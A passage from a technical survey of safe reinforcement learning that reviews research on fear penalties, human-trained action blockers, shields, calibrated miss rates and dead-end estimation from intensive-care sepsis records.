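3. The penalty can only lower an average, so the original reward of π_F, without the penalty, is at least as high as its penalised one.

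With a perfect fear model, which outputs exactly 1 inside the danger zone and 0 outside it, we can also show that the fearful agent goes there no more than the original optimum does. Let D(π) be the share of time that π spends in the danger zone. The penalised average is now exactly J(π) − λD(π), and π_F maximises it, so

J(π_F) − λD(π_F) ≥ J(π*) − λD(π*)

which rearranges to

λ · [ D(π_F) − D(π*) ] ≤ J(π_F) − J(π*)

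No policy earns more than π* on the original task, so the right-hand side is zero or negative and D(π_F) is at most D(π*). This doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes, since an agent could spend less time in the zone but visit more dangerous parts of it.

The bound on lost reward is useful only if the optimal policy almost never goes near danger. With λ = 40, it says nothing once ε reaches 0.025, because 40 × 0.025 = 1 and the average reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway. In Adventure Seeker, a player that hovers around 0.90 spends about two steps in 10,000 above 0.95. If the danger zone starts there, the loss is at most 0.008, compared with an average reward of about 0.9. (By the strict definition, every position in this game is a danger state, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit and could in principle throw the player over the edge from anywhere.)

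Delivering a parcel to a customer beside the staircase might take the delivery robot ten steps inside the danger zone. At full fear, the penalties for those steps would total 400, against a reward of 10 for the delivery, so the robot would leave the parcel undelivered.

Theorem 2 covers a fear model trained on a limited number of examples. The model's errors lower the agent's average return, but this loss shrinks as the number of examples grows. A larger fear factor increases the loss, and a more flexible class of classifiers needs more examples. The theorem also allows the agent to plan with a smaller discount factor than the true one. Errors in the fear model then reduce the return less, because distant steps count for less, but the agent becomes more short-sighted.

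The examples are supposed to come from the states the agent will visit, but each change to the fear model changes the policy, and the new policy visits different states. An appendix therefore adds a further term, which grows with λ and with the difference between the old and new visitation distributions. Collecting more examples under the old policy doesn't reduce this term. It disappears only when the policy stops changing, and a changing policy causes the Sisyphean curse.

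Both theorems concern agents that find the exact optimum. The DQN in Adventure Seeker found a nearly optimal policy and then lost it. Only the experiments can establish that fear would prevent this, because the theorems only bound the quality of the optimum.

### Results in five games

Lipton and colleagues compared an ordinary DQN with the same DQN plus a fear model. On the two toy problems, they also tested a DQN that learned from the average value of its own next actions instead of the value of the best one. Some colleagues had suspected that the failures came from a mismatch between the policy the agent follows and the one it evaluates. Removing that mismatch did not stop the failures.

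| Game | Fear radius | Ordinary DQN | DQN with fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | Kept falling at a constant rate | Stopped falling within 14 episodes, in every run |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | Kept failing at a constant rate | Far fewer catastrophes |
| Seaquest | 5 | Lower reward | Higher reward, similar catastrophe rate |
| Asteroids | 5 | Lower reward | Much higher reward |
| Freeway | 5 | No reward in a few thousand episodes | Improved quickly |

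Adventure Seeker gives the clearest evidence that fear can stop the cycle, but the comparison changes two things at once. The ordinary DQN got a return of 0 for a fall, whereas the fearful one got a penalty of up to 40 for falling and also a penalty for coming near the edge. Testing a DQN with only the penalty for falling would have separated the two effects. The Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues suggests that this penalty alone would not have been enough, but it used a different game and algorithm.

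In Freeway, intrinsic fear helped the agent start learning, which is a real advantage but has little to do with remembering an old danger. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side, which an agent acting at random practically never does. The ordinary DQN therefore had no reward to learn from. Adding the fear model gave the agent some information about traffic, which was enough to get it started.

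The most worrying case is Seaquest, where a diver earns points by shooting fish and dies on touching one or running out of oxygen. The fearful agent had fewer catastrophes early in training but later accepted more of them in exchange for a higher score. The fear factor in the Atari games was only 0.5, so if a fish was worth one point, a single hit would have offset the penalty for two steps at full fear. The method's assumption probably also fails here, since a diver who keeps well away from fish will find it hard to shoot them.

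Whether this trade was a mistake depends on whether losing a life should count as a catastrophe. In Seaquest, a good player might well sacrifice a life, but the same agent would have been unacceptable if the deaths had been real.

Lipton and colleagues also state that the method needs some warning distance before a catastrophe. If one wrong action could cause a catastrophe from any state, there would be no danger zone to learn, or the zone would cover everything. The danger buffer is also empty until catastrophes happen. The successful Cart-Pole agents with a short radius still needed a few hundred catastrophes, which is acceptable in simulation but not with a real car.

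### How large should the penalty be?

Lipton and colleagues chose λ by hand for each type of game. Later work calculates how large a penalty must be for an optimal agent to avoid catastrophe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as one the agent can never leave, with a reward of −C at every step from then on. Suppose ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1, and that after an unsafe action, a catastrophe follows within H steps whatever the agent does. The agent can earn at most 1 per step until then, while a safe agent earns at least 0 per step forever. The safe choice is better whenever

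C > 1/γ^H − 1

With γ = 0.99 and H = 5, a C of about 0.05 is enough. With H = 100, C has to exceed 1.7 because the agent has more time to collect rewards and discounts the penalty more.

These amounts are small because the calculation assumes that the agent has a perfectly safe alternative. When every policy carries some risk, the penalty needed depends on how much the agent can reduce that risk. *ROSARL* (2023) calls this *controllability* and measures it by the smallest difference between any two policies in their chance of reaching a safe goal. Suppose the robot falls on 1.1% of trips if it hurries and 1.0% if it is careful, and hurrying earns one extra point per trip. The penalty for a fall must then exceed 1,000 points for the careful policy to score higher. The size of the environment also matters, because if ordinary steps lose points, a long safe route may score worse than a short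 fatal one.

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, apply the same kind of reasoning to a learned risk estimate. Their classifier judges a state and an action together. It also avoids a weakness in the safe buffer of Lipton and colleagues, where a state counts as safe merely because the catastrophe came more than k steps later. No one can confirm that a state will never lead to disaster, so Zhang and Guo contrast examples that led to unsafe states with a random sample of all experience. If the classifier outputs f, which they limit to at most 0.5, the estimated risk is

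p = f / (1 − f)

The agent learns from r − λp. The software stops an episode as soon as p for the next step exceeds a threshold, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

They also derive a minimum for λ, assuming that risk rises linearly towards the catastrophe. For a fatal episode of 100 steps, with risk starting at 0, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must exceed about 18 if the unsafe region begins at a risk of 0.9. If the region begins at 0.5, about 5.3 is enough, because the agent receives the penalty over 50 steps instead of 10. The linear assumption is doubtful at the edge of a staircase, where the risk can go from almost nothing to near certainty in two steps.

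Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, where falling over counted as a safety violation. Over a million steps, it achieved high returns with few falls and did much better than two methods that penalised only a cost signal from the environment. It did slightly worse than the method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* on two robots and better on the other two. Some of its safety came from ending risky episodes early, which prevents a fall in a simulator but won't stop a real robot from falling once it has stumbled.

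A designer can use these calculations to find a penalty that makes the safe policy optimal, but they don't ensure that the agent remembers the penalty, as the Pong experiment showed. A large enough reward can also outweigh any finite penalty. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, 2022) instead proposes storing past catastrophic mistakes in a database and blocking the agent from repeating them.

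### Learning fear without dying first

The danger examples can be staged rather than taken from the agent's own disasters. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) did this in a simulated street scene in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. The agent had to reach a goal along a pavement, and stepping into the road ended the episode without a penalty. For each danger example, the researchers placed the agent somewhere safe and moved it into the road within three actions. They recorded 38 such sequences and 38 harmless ones. A memory network then compared the agent's last three images with the stored sequences, and the agent received a negative reward if the resemblance exceeded a threshold.

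Episodes lasted at most 150 steps. An ordinary PPO agent averaged 115 steps, and agents with fear averaged 129 at a low threshold, 135 at a medium one and 108 at a high one. Fear therefore kept the agent out of the road somewhat longer at the low and medium thresholds, though surviving longer is easier for an agent that makes no progress. The agents with fear didn't learn the task. The average task reward was 0.001 or less in every case, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that starts from an optimal policy.

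Sanchez and colleagues also tested a fear model that used single images instead of sequences. It made the agent less safe because it always produced some fear, even in harmless places. The agent accumulated a penalty of nearly 30 per episode, about half a point per step, and the quickest way to stop the penalty was to end the episode by walking into the road. Episodes lasted only 61 steps on average. The untrained fear model in the Adventure Seeker example would create the same incentive. Designers who subtract fear from reward should check that it is close to zero in ordinary situations.

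People can also supply a warning signal. McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Visceral Machines*, trained a reward function on human pulse measurements, which change when a person drives fast round a bend or stands near a cliff edge. This signal is available before any accident, but it reflects what frightens people, and people are often calm in dangerous situations.

### Distances and memories in place of a fixed radius

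A fear model with a fixed radius gives the same label, 1, to a state one step from disaster and a state four steps away. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) replaces this label with a *steps-to-cost* model, which estimates a probability distribution over the number of steps to an unsafe state. For the delivery robot, it might estimate a 10% chance of a fall within five steps and a 60% chance that no fall is near.

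The agent receives these estimates as an extra input, alongside its observation of the environment, and learns how to use them. It isn't penalized for them, which avoids one cause of excessive caution. Early bad experiences can have a lasting influence on a network, so agents that receive heavy penalties at the start of training may permanently stop exploring. The model learns from the agent's entire experience under many different policies, and it can carry over to new tasks. But because the estimates don't directly affect the reward, an agent could still forget how to respond to a warning it continues to receive.

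Other methods store unsafe experiences and compare new situations with them directly. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), the agent has a "flashbulb memory" of states in which it violated a constraint. The more closely its current state resembles these, the higher the extra cost it receives. This extra cost is meant to offset agents' tendency to underestimate the cost of unsafe actions.

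This memory stores unsafe states encountered by the policy from the previous round of training, so that it stays relevant to the agent's current behavior. This suits an agent that regularly violates constraints. But if an agent has learned to avoid the stairs, the memory may lose its records of old falls, just as a replay buffer does.

*Learning From Failures* (2026) stores the states and actions of short, unsuccessful episodes, along with the total reward that followed. The agent uses this memory when *choosing* actions, to steer a robot away from the unstable positions where it failed before. An agent with such a memory can act safely even while its value estimates are wrong, as long as the memory contains a similar failure.

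### Fear combined with an expert driver

The most extensive recent test of fear comes from driving. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present a method called SAGE. It has several networks that predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation. Fear is a weighted average of the predicted violation and the networks' uncertainty:

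F = β · cost + (1 − β) · uncertainty

An agent with this kind of fear can be wary of a situation in which it has never had an accident. However, the uncertainty term averages how uncertain each network is about its own prediction and doesn't measure how much the networks disagree, so it could be low in an unfamiliar situation where they are all confident but wrong.

SAGE subtracts λF from the learning target, much as Lipton and colleagues did, but it adjusts λ automatically. It raises λ when average fear is above a target level and lowers it when average fear is below. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose λ, but the average can hide rare moments of extreme fear. For example, an agent could meet a target of 0.05 by driving at full fear in one step out of twenty and at no fear in the rest.

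When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert briefly takes control, and the agent learns to imitate the expert's actions. The threshold drops when the networks have been predicting badly, so the expert intervenes sooner in unfamiliar traffic.

Hu and colleagues trained agents on 400 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 100 others. Each scene also had an adversarial version, in which the other vehicles behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in suddenly. FNI-RL is an earlier driving method with a learned fear signal.

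| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Success, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no fear | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE didn't achieve this by crawling. Its average speed in adversarial traffic was 7.9 metres per second, against 8.4 for SAC.

SAGE also had an expert to learn from, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from fear. In a separate experiment, agents drove one route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to another. Average fear and expert takeovers rose right after the switch and later declined, and SAGE lost less of its performance than SAC or FNI-RL. But SAGE's expert on the second route was a policy that had already trained on that route, and an engineer who has such a policy could use it instead of SAGE.

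A test with a small real vehicle gives a better comparison, because some of the competing methods also learned from people. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials across four indoor obstacle courses. HG-DAgger, which imitates human corrections but has no fear signal, succeeded in 70, and SAC in 47. With only 80 trials, SAGE's true failure rate could still be nearly 4%, which would be far too high for a car on a public road. Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be too low or too high when sensors fail or a situation is highly unusual, so the expert could take over too late.

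## Can known catastrophic actions simply be blocked?

A penalty for falling protects the delivery robot only as long as its network retains what it learned from the penalty. A *shield*, which removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices, works even if the agent has forgotten why they are unsafe. If the robot's estimates drift until "forward" looks best at the top step, the shield sends the wheels a different command, and the robot doesn't fall. But a shield requires a way to identify unsafe actions. This can be hand-written rules, a list of past mistakes, or a *blocker*, a classifier that has learned to recognise catastrophic actions.

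### From a human overseer to an automatic one

Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker to imitate a person. Their scheme, HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning), has four steps:

1. A person watches a new agent from its first action, with the game slowed down. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead and gives the agent a penalty. The software stores every state and proposed action, along with whether the person intervened.
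2. The game pauses while a neural network learns to predict the person's decision from the screen and the proposed action.
3. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the designers choose the threshold above which the blocker stops an action. Letting a catastrophe through is far worse than stopping a harmless action, so they can start with a very low threshold and raise it only until the agent is able to learn the game.
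4. The blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at normal speed. The blocker stays on permanently, in case the agent explores at random or forgets.

The blocker must also replace each action it blocks. In Pong, the replacement was always to move the paddle up. In Space Invaders, the blocker kept the agent's movement but removed "fire". In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the action the blocker rated least dangerous always remained available.

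The penalty is still useful when a block prevents the harm, because it gives the agent a reason to stop proposing the action. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without the penalty. It had to move a puck to a target without entering a forbidden area, which a direct route would cross about a quarter of the time. The agent did better than it would have by always taking the direct route, but it never found the best policy. It learned about the danger only because the blocker sometimes missed a catastrophe.

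### Results in three games

Humans oversaw the agents for about four and a half hours per game, and the blocker then ran for another 12 to 24 hours. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001, which still amounts to 1,000 deaths over 10 million frames.

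Blocking didn't seem to slow learning. HIRL agents improved faster than agents that received penalties but no blocking, and they reached much higher scores.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. It stopped every catastrophe by A3C agents with other designs, by a DoubleDQN agent, and by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The last agent was the hardest test because it had learned to seek out the catastrophe. But catastrophes are easy to detect in Pong, where the blocker only needed to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

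Deaths in Road Runner are more varied. After about 16 million frames, the agent's exploration led it into situations that an early version of the blocker misjudged, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the blocker. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

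A test on held-out data might not have revealed the problem, because those data came from the agent's first hours, before its behaviour changed. A blocker is therefore exposed to the same self-induced shift as the agent it protects. Designers can add further periods of human oversight as the agent changes, but this takes more of people's time.

### How much human labour a blocker needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

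C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time the person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about four and a half hours

The new agent kept this number low by making so many mistakes. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the experiment had started with a pre-trained agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

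0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days

of watching without a break. An agent that learns quickly can therefore be more expensive to oversee than a slow one.

Dangers that are hard to reach cause a similar problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from, which would take a person at least a year to watch. Even in Space Invaders, the agent responded to the first blocks by staying to the left of the leftmost barrier, where it couldn't shoot any barrier. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for the other barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen instead.

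Xu and colleagues made catastrophes more common while they collected labels. They hid the penalty so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid obstacles, and sometimes started it right beside one. Labelling took three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot, which at 0.1 seconds per label is more than 100,000 labels per task. Making catastrophes more common is convenient in a simulator, but on a real staircase it would require an overseer who never reacts too late.

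### Never making the same mistake twice

A much simpler shield needs only one example of each mistake. Shperberg, Liu and Stone call the problem it solves a *POMDP with catastrophic actions*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is an MDP in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. In their version, some state-action pairs are catastrophic, and the agent doesn't know in advance which ones. The agent must maximize reward without repeating any catastrophic pair.

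ShieldPPO adds a table to ordinary PPO. When an action turns out to be catastrophic, the algorithm adds the state and action to the table. Before every later choice, it sets the probability of each action listed for the current state to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot's policy at the top step is "forward" with probability 0.7, "turn" with 0.2 and "stop" with 0.1. Once "forward" is in the table for that state, the probabilities become 0, 0.67 and 0.33, and the probability of "forward" there stays at 0 however the network changes. If the table lists every action in a state, a default policy takes over.

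A table is also easy to copy. After one robot's fall, every robot that shares the table will refuse to take the same step.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The states must be discrete, so that the agent can return to exactly the same one. The catastrophic state-action pairs that agents run into must be few enough to store. The agent also needs a signal that identifies which of its actions was catastrophic.

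Shperberg and colleagues tested ShieldPPO in *LavaGrid*, a grid in which an agent walks to a goal. About 94% of episodes contain no lava. The rest use one of about 2 × 10²⁵ possible lava layouts, most of them extremely rare. The agent can't see lava. It receives a code that identifies the layout, except that all the very rare layouts share one code. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava, which ends the episode.

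ShieldPPO was the only algorithm that reached the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. CPO, the constrained method from the robot speed-limit experiments, settled on a good but inferior policy. Ordinary PPO and WCSAC, an algorithm designed to avoid risk, mostly learned to stand still. This is partly because, leaving aside the rewards for ordinary steps, an agent that hits lava on more than about 1% of its trips does better by not setting out. WCSAC made even fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO because it hardly moved.

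Ten agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten with separate tables, and ten without a shield never reached it. In another test with three possible goals, ShieldPPO succeeded after 30,000 steps on average, while agents trained with all the other algorithms stood still.

However, LavaGrid favours a table. Its designers made the lava on each tile unrelated to the lava on the others, so that no method could learn from one mistake how to avoid another. Staircases resemble each other, but a table can't use a fall down one to prevent a fall down another. A robot that looks up camera images in a table could even fall down the same staircase again after a small change in the light, because the new image wouldn't match the stored one. Even a table that prevented every repeated mistake would still let the agent make each different mistake once.

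A classifier such as the HIRL blocker can generalise to a staircase that wasn't in its training data, but it can also miss a known catastrophic action or block a harmless one. Shperberg and colleagues suggest a hybrid shield that uses a table to block known mistakes and a classifier to block similar ones, but they didn't test it.

They also suggest saving memory by deleting mistakes that agents rarely encounter. But a robot that had avoided the stairs for years could then lose the entry for the top step. A *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure, is a safer way to save memory. It never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that isn't there, so the shield would block every recorded mistake and occasionally a safe action.

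### Which action made the catastrophe inevitable?

The last action before a catastrophe is often not the one to block. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of a chain of states

s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → … → sₙ

in which both available actions lead to the next state and sₙ is a disaster. Once the agent is in s₁, nothing can save it. A table that lists both actions in the second-to-last state prevents nothing, because the default policy has no better action to offer. The shield has to stop the action that leads *into* s₁.

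If a program has a complete model of an environment without chance events, it can work backwards to find the action that made a catastrophe unavoidable. It marks every catastrophic state, then every state in which all actions lead to marked states, and repeats the second step until no more states can be marked. The fatal action takes the agent from an unmarked state to a marked one. When no such model is available, Shperberg and colleagues propose rewinding the episode in a simulator, or having experts investigate it as they investigate plane crashes. Experts can investigate only if catastrophes are rare. Ideally, they would produce a rule that covers a whole family of mistakes.

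HIRL avoided the problem by using only catastrophes that the agent could avert at the last moment. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the agent must act earlier, using two versions of their puck with the same top speed. One can stop within a single step, while the other brakes so weakly that it needs 13. A version of HIRL with the same kind of blocker protected the first puck but not the second, because it stopped actions only when the puck was already too close to stop in time.

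The paper's method first runs the agent's policy several steps ahead in a learned model of the environment and applies the blocker to each imagined step. If the blocker flags any step as catastrophic, a planner takes over immediately. This almost eliminated catastrophes for both pucks. However, the designer still has to know roughly how far ahead to look, and the learned model has to predict the braking distance accurately.

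When chance is involved, a catastrophe may result from a series of choices that each raise the risk, rather than from a single fatal action. A shield can then permit only actions after which the agent could still stay safe for the next *h* steps with a given probability. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) used this rule with a probability of 95% and varied *h*. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one that offers a higher reward, then has to follow its choice for 100 steps. With *h* at 75 or less, the shield permitted the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly. With *h* at 100, the shield blocked it, and none did.

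Looking further ahead can reduce the agent's reward. In another environment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. As *h* rose from 6 to 200, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward also fell, from 24.6 to 1.2.

### Shields that learn the risks

To calculate such probabilities, a shield traditionally needs the exact chance of every transition. Brorholt and colleagues' method needs only a list of which transitions are possible. As the agent explores, the software counts how often each one happens, estimates a range for its probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Suppose the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% estimate and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic one uses 10% and permits it.

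Near the gravity well, 99.2% of episodes without a shield were unsafe, despite a large penalty. With a cautious learned shield, about 4% were unsafe. A shield that used the true probabilities was no safer (4.5%), but it let the agent earn more than twice as much reward.

A cautious shield can also block the exploration needed to improve it. It treats an untried action much like one known to be dangerous, so the agent never collects the data that would show the action to be safe. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, this sometimes made the agent less safe by keeping it on a familiar but mediocre route. The algorithm therefore lets the agent's random exploratory actions, about one step in twenty, bypass the shield. That may be acceptable when mistakes are recoverable, but not when a random action could send a robot down a staircase.

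In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead collect the data before training, by trying every action in every state of a simulator. They prove, at a chosen confidence level, that any policy the shield permits keeps the risk below a set limit. The proof depends on a confidence interval for each probability rather than a single best estimate. If the robot has crossed a wet floor ten times without slipping, the best estimate of its risk is zero, but a 95% interval of the type they use extends to about 31%. After 1,000 safe crossings, the interval extends to 0.4%.

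In the experiments, shields based on best estimates often broke the safety limit when data were scarce. The interval-based shields stayed within it, but the agents earned less reward until there were many samples. In one version of Pacman, small samples left too much uncertainty to build a shield. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

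Without a simulator, a shield can use a fixed set of past recordings. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this helped most when the dataset was small and improved the worst 1% of runs more than the average.

*ProSh* (2025) doesn't need a model of the environment. It uses a learned estimate of future costs to mix the agent's action probabilities with a backup action, so that the expected cost stays within a budget. If this estimate comes from a neural network that keeps training, the network could in principle forget old dangers, as a Q-function does.

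### The price of a low miss rate

The HIRL blocker's threshold was chosen by trial and error. Newer methods set the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which limits how often the blocker misses a danger. The method in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) also requires much less work from the overseer, who only watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe.

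The simplest version stores the state at which each unsafe run was stopped and measures the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour. With 25 unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the 21st smallest of these distances becomes the threshold. The system raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within that distance of any stored state. A better version also uses the robot's distance from known safe states, which reduces false alarms.

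The better version was tested on a simulated drone that had crashed into unknown obstacles in 52% of its demonstration flights. The guarantee implies that at most about 10% of flights would crash without a warning, and none of the 50 test flights crashed.

With so few examples, the guarantee can't be very strict. The lowest miss rate that N examples can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), or about 4% for 25 examples. A miss rate of one in a thousand, which may still be too high for a real catastrophe, requires 999 examples. The guarantee also assumes that later failures come from the same policy as the labelled ones, which is no longer true if the drone keeps learning.

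A shield that misses few hazards can block so many safe actions that the robot becomes nearly useless. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained shields for a ball that had to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a block. The ball's planner used a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts what will happen next. One shield used these numbers, and another had its own image network, trained only to tell safe actions from hazards. The table gives the share of safe actions that each shield blocked.

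| Permitted miss rate | Shield using the planner's description | Shield with its own image network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The planner's description no longer included the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, the first shield never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one. It could meet the 2% limit only by forbidding a great many actions everywhere. Even then, it missed 15% of the hazards that the block caused, because the limit applies to the average over all hazards. At the 2% setting, the ball reached its goal in 39% of runs with this shield, compared with 72% with either the other shield or no shield. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped.

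World models can also make wrong predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car heading into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a shield that relied on the model would have let the car continue. Their shield trains several networks to predict the next step and treats strong disagreement between their predictions as a danger in itself.

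They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a shield, in 30% with an ordinary learned shield, and in 20% with theirs. Their shield intervened about five times as often as the ordinary one, and the share of trials in which the arm ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

Seo and colleagues set their threshold for disagreement before deployment, whereas *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the shield's caution while the robot is running. After each step, the software compares the model's prediction with the camera image and plans for worse outcomes if the errors have been large. This could help when the surroundings change. Researchers have also tested other shields under such changes, including the one in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025).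 But the software can detect an error only after the robot has acted, so it can't prevent a catastrophe caused by the first bad prediction, such as a fall down the stairs.

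## Can an agent learn about danger from recorded or imagined failures?

Fear models and blockers learn from examples of catastrophe. In most of the experiments described so far, the agent produced those examples through its own mistakes, but designers can also get them from hospital records of patients who died, accidents that engineers stage under supervision, accidents simulated by a learned model of the environment, or partly trained agents, which fail more often than fully trained ones. Training on these examples can prevent many of the deployed agent's early mistakes, but it helps less if the dangers the agent meets don't resemble them.

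### Dead ends

A *dead end* is a state from which the agent will eventually reach a bad ending, whatever it does. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way for an agent to explore without entering dead ends too often. Besides its ordinary Q-function, the agent learns a second one, Q_D, with a reward of −1 for reaching a bad ending, 0 for everything else, and no discounting.

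Q_D(s, a) is therefore between −1 and 0. Its absolute value is the probability of a bad ending if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. A state's value falls to −1 only when every action there leads to disaster. Q_D can identify the action that made a catastrophe inevitable, even if the catastrophe comes a hundred steps later. It doesn't require a complete model, as working backwards through the states would.

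The agent then limits how often it takes each action:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The right-hand side is the best remaining chance of avoiding a bad ending. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by two of the method's inventors (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), describes a "secured random walk", which divides each action's cap by the sum of the caps to get that action's probability. When the delivery robot is on a wet floor near the stairs, the caps sum to 2.1.

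| Action | Chance of a bad ending | Cap | Probability in the secured random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 80% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Turn | 10% | 90% | 42.9% |
| Stop | 0% | 100% | 47.6% |

Choosing uniformly at random would give the robot a 30% chance of a bad ending. The secured random walk reduces it to about 12%.

The patent application tests the rule on a "bridge game", in which any step off a narrow path leads to a dead end of random length. With ordinary exploration, Q-learning could need millions of episodes to learn to cross bridges of 11 to 15 steps. With the secured random walk, it learned to cross a 25-step bridge in under 3,000 episodes.

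This makes exploration more efficient, but the rule is too lenient for real catastrophes. It lets the agent choose an action up to 99% of the time if that action has a 1% risk of disaster, even when a safe alternative is available, and such risks soon accumulate. If all three actions carried a 90% risk, the caps would total only 30%, so no policy could obey them. The patent application also mentions a stricter version that rules out actions beyond a threshold.

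The agent also has to enter dead ends to learn about them. Q_D starts at 0 everywhere, which the patent application calls a "presumption of innocence", so at first every action has a cap of 100%.

### Learning from intensive-care records

An agent can learn from recorded outcomes instead of its own failures. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) used records from 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Each time step covered four hours, and the 25 possible actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

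One network learned Q_D, with death as the bad ending. A second learned Q_R, the best chance of recovery, as a check on the first. The software raised a red flag for a patient's state when a network's median estimate over the 25 treatments fell below its threshold, which was −0.25 for Q_D and 0.75 for Q_R. Taken literally, a Q_D of −0.25 means a 25% chance of death with the best later treatment, far from a certain dead end. The researchers chose these thresholds because they best separated the patients who died from those who survived, and they warn that a red flag doesn't prove a patient is beyond help.

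They tested the networks on patients whose records they had held back from training. A day before death, the red-flag threshold marked more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Two days before death, it identified 2.7% of these patients as in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Survivors far outnumbered patients who died, so even this low rate can produce a large share of the flags. If both percentages apply to the whole test group of 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, the flags cover about eight patients who died and five who survived.

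Persistent flags are more informative. Of the patients who died, 32.6% (about 92) stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors (about 13).

It is harder to establish whether different treatment would have saved anyone. Fatemi and colleagues compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, and found that the two groups had similar risk estimates and organ failure scores until the first flag. They concluded that the groups were not inherently different, and that treatment may have helped push some patients into dead ends. But the patients could have differed in ways the records don't capture. Doctors also sharply increased fluids and vasopressors just before the flags appeared. They may have done so because they noticed patients getting worse, in which case the heavy treatment would be a response to the danger rather than its cause.

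The estimates could also fail at another hospital, where the researchers didn't test them. They counted the last record of a dying patient as the bad ending, even if the patient had asked to stop treatment. A hospital that decided differently when to end care would produce different "dead ends" from the same illnesses. The networks also have to extrapolate for treatments that doctors rarely gave to a certain kind of patient.

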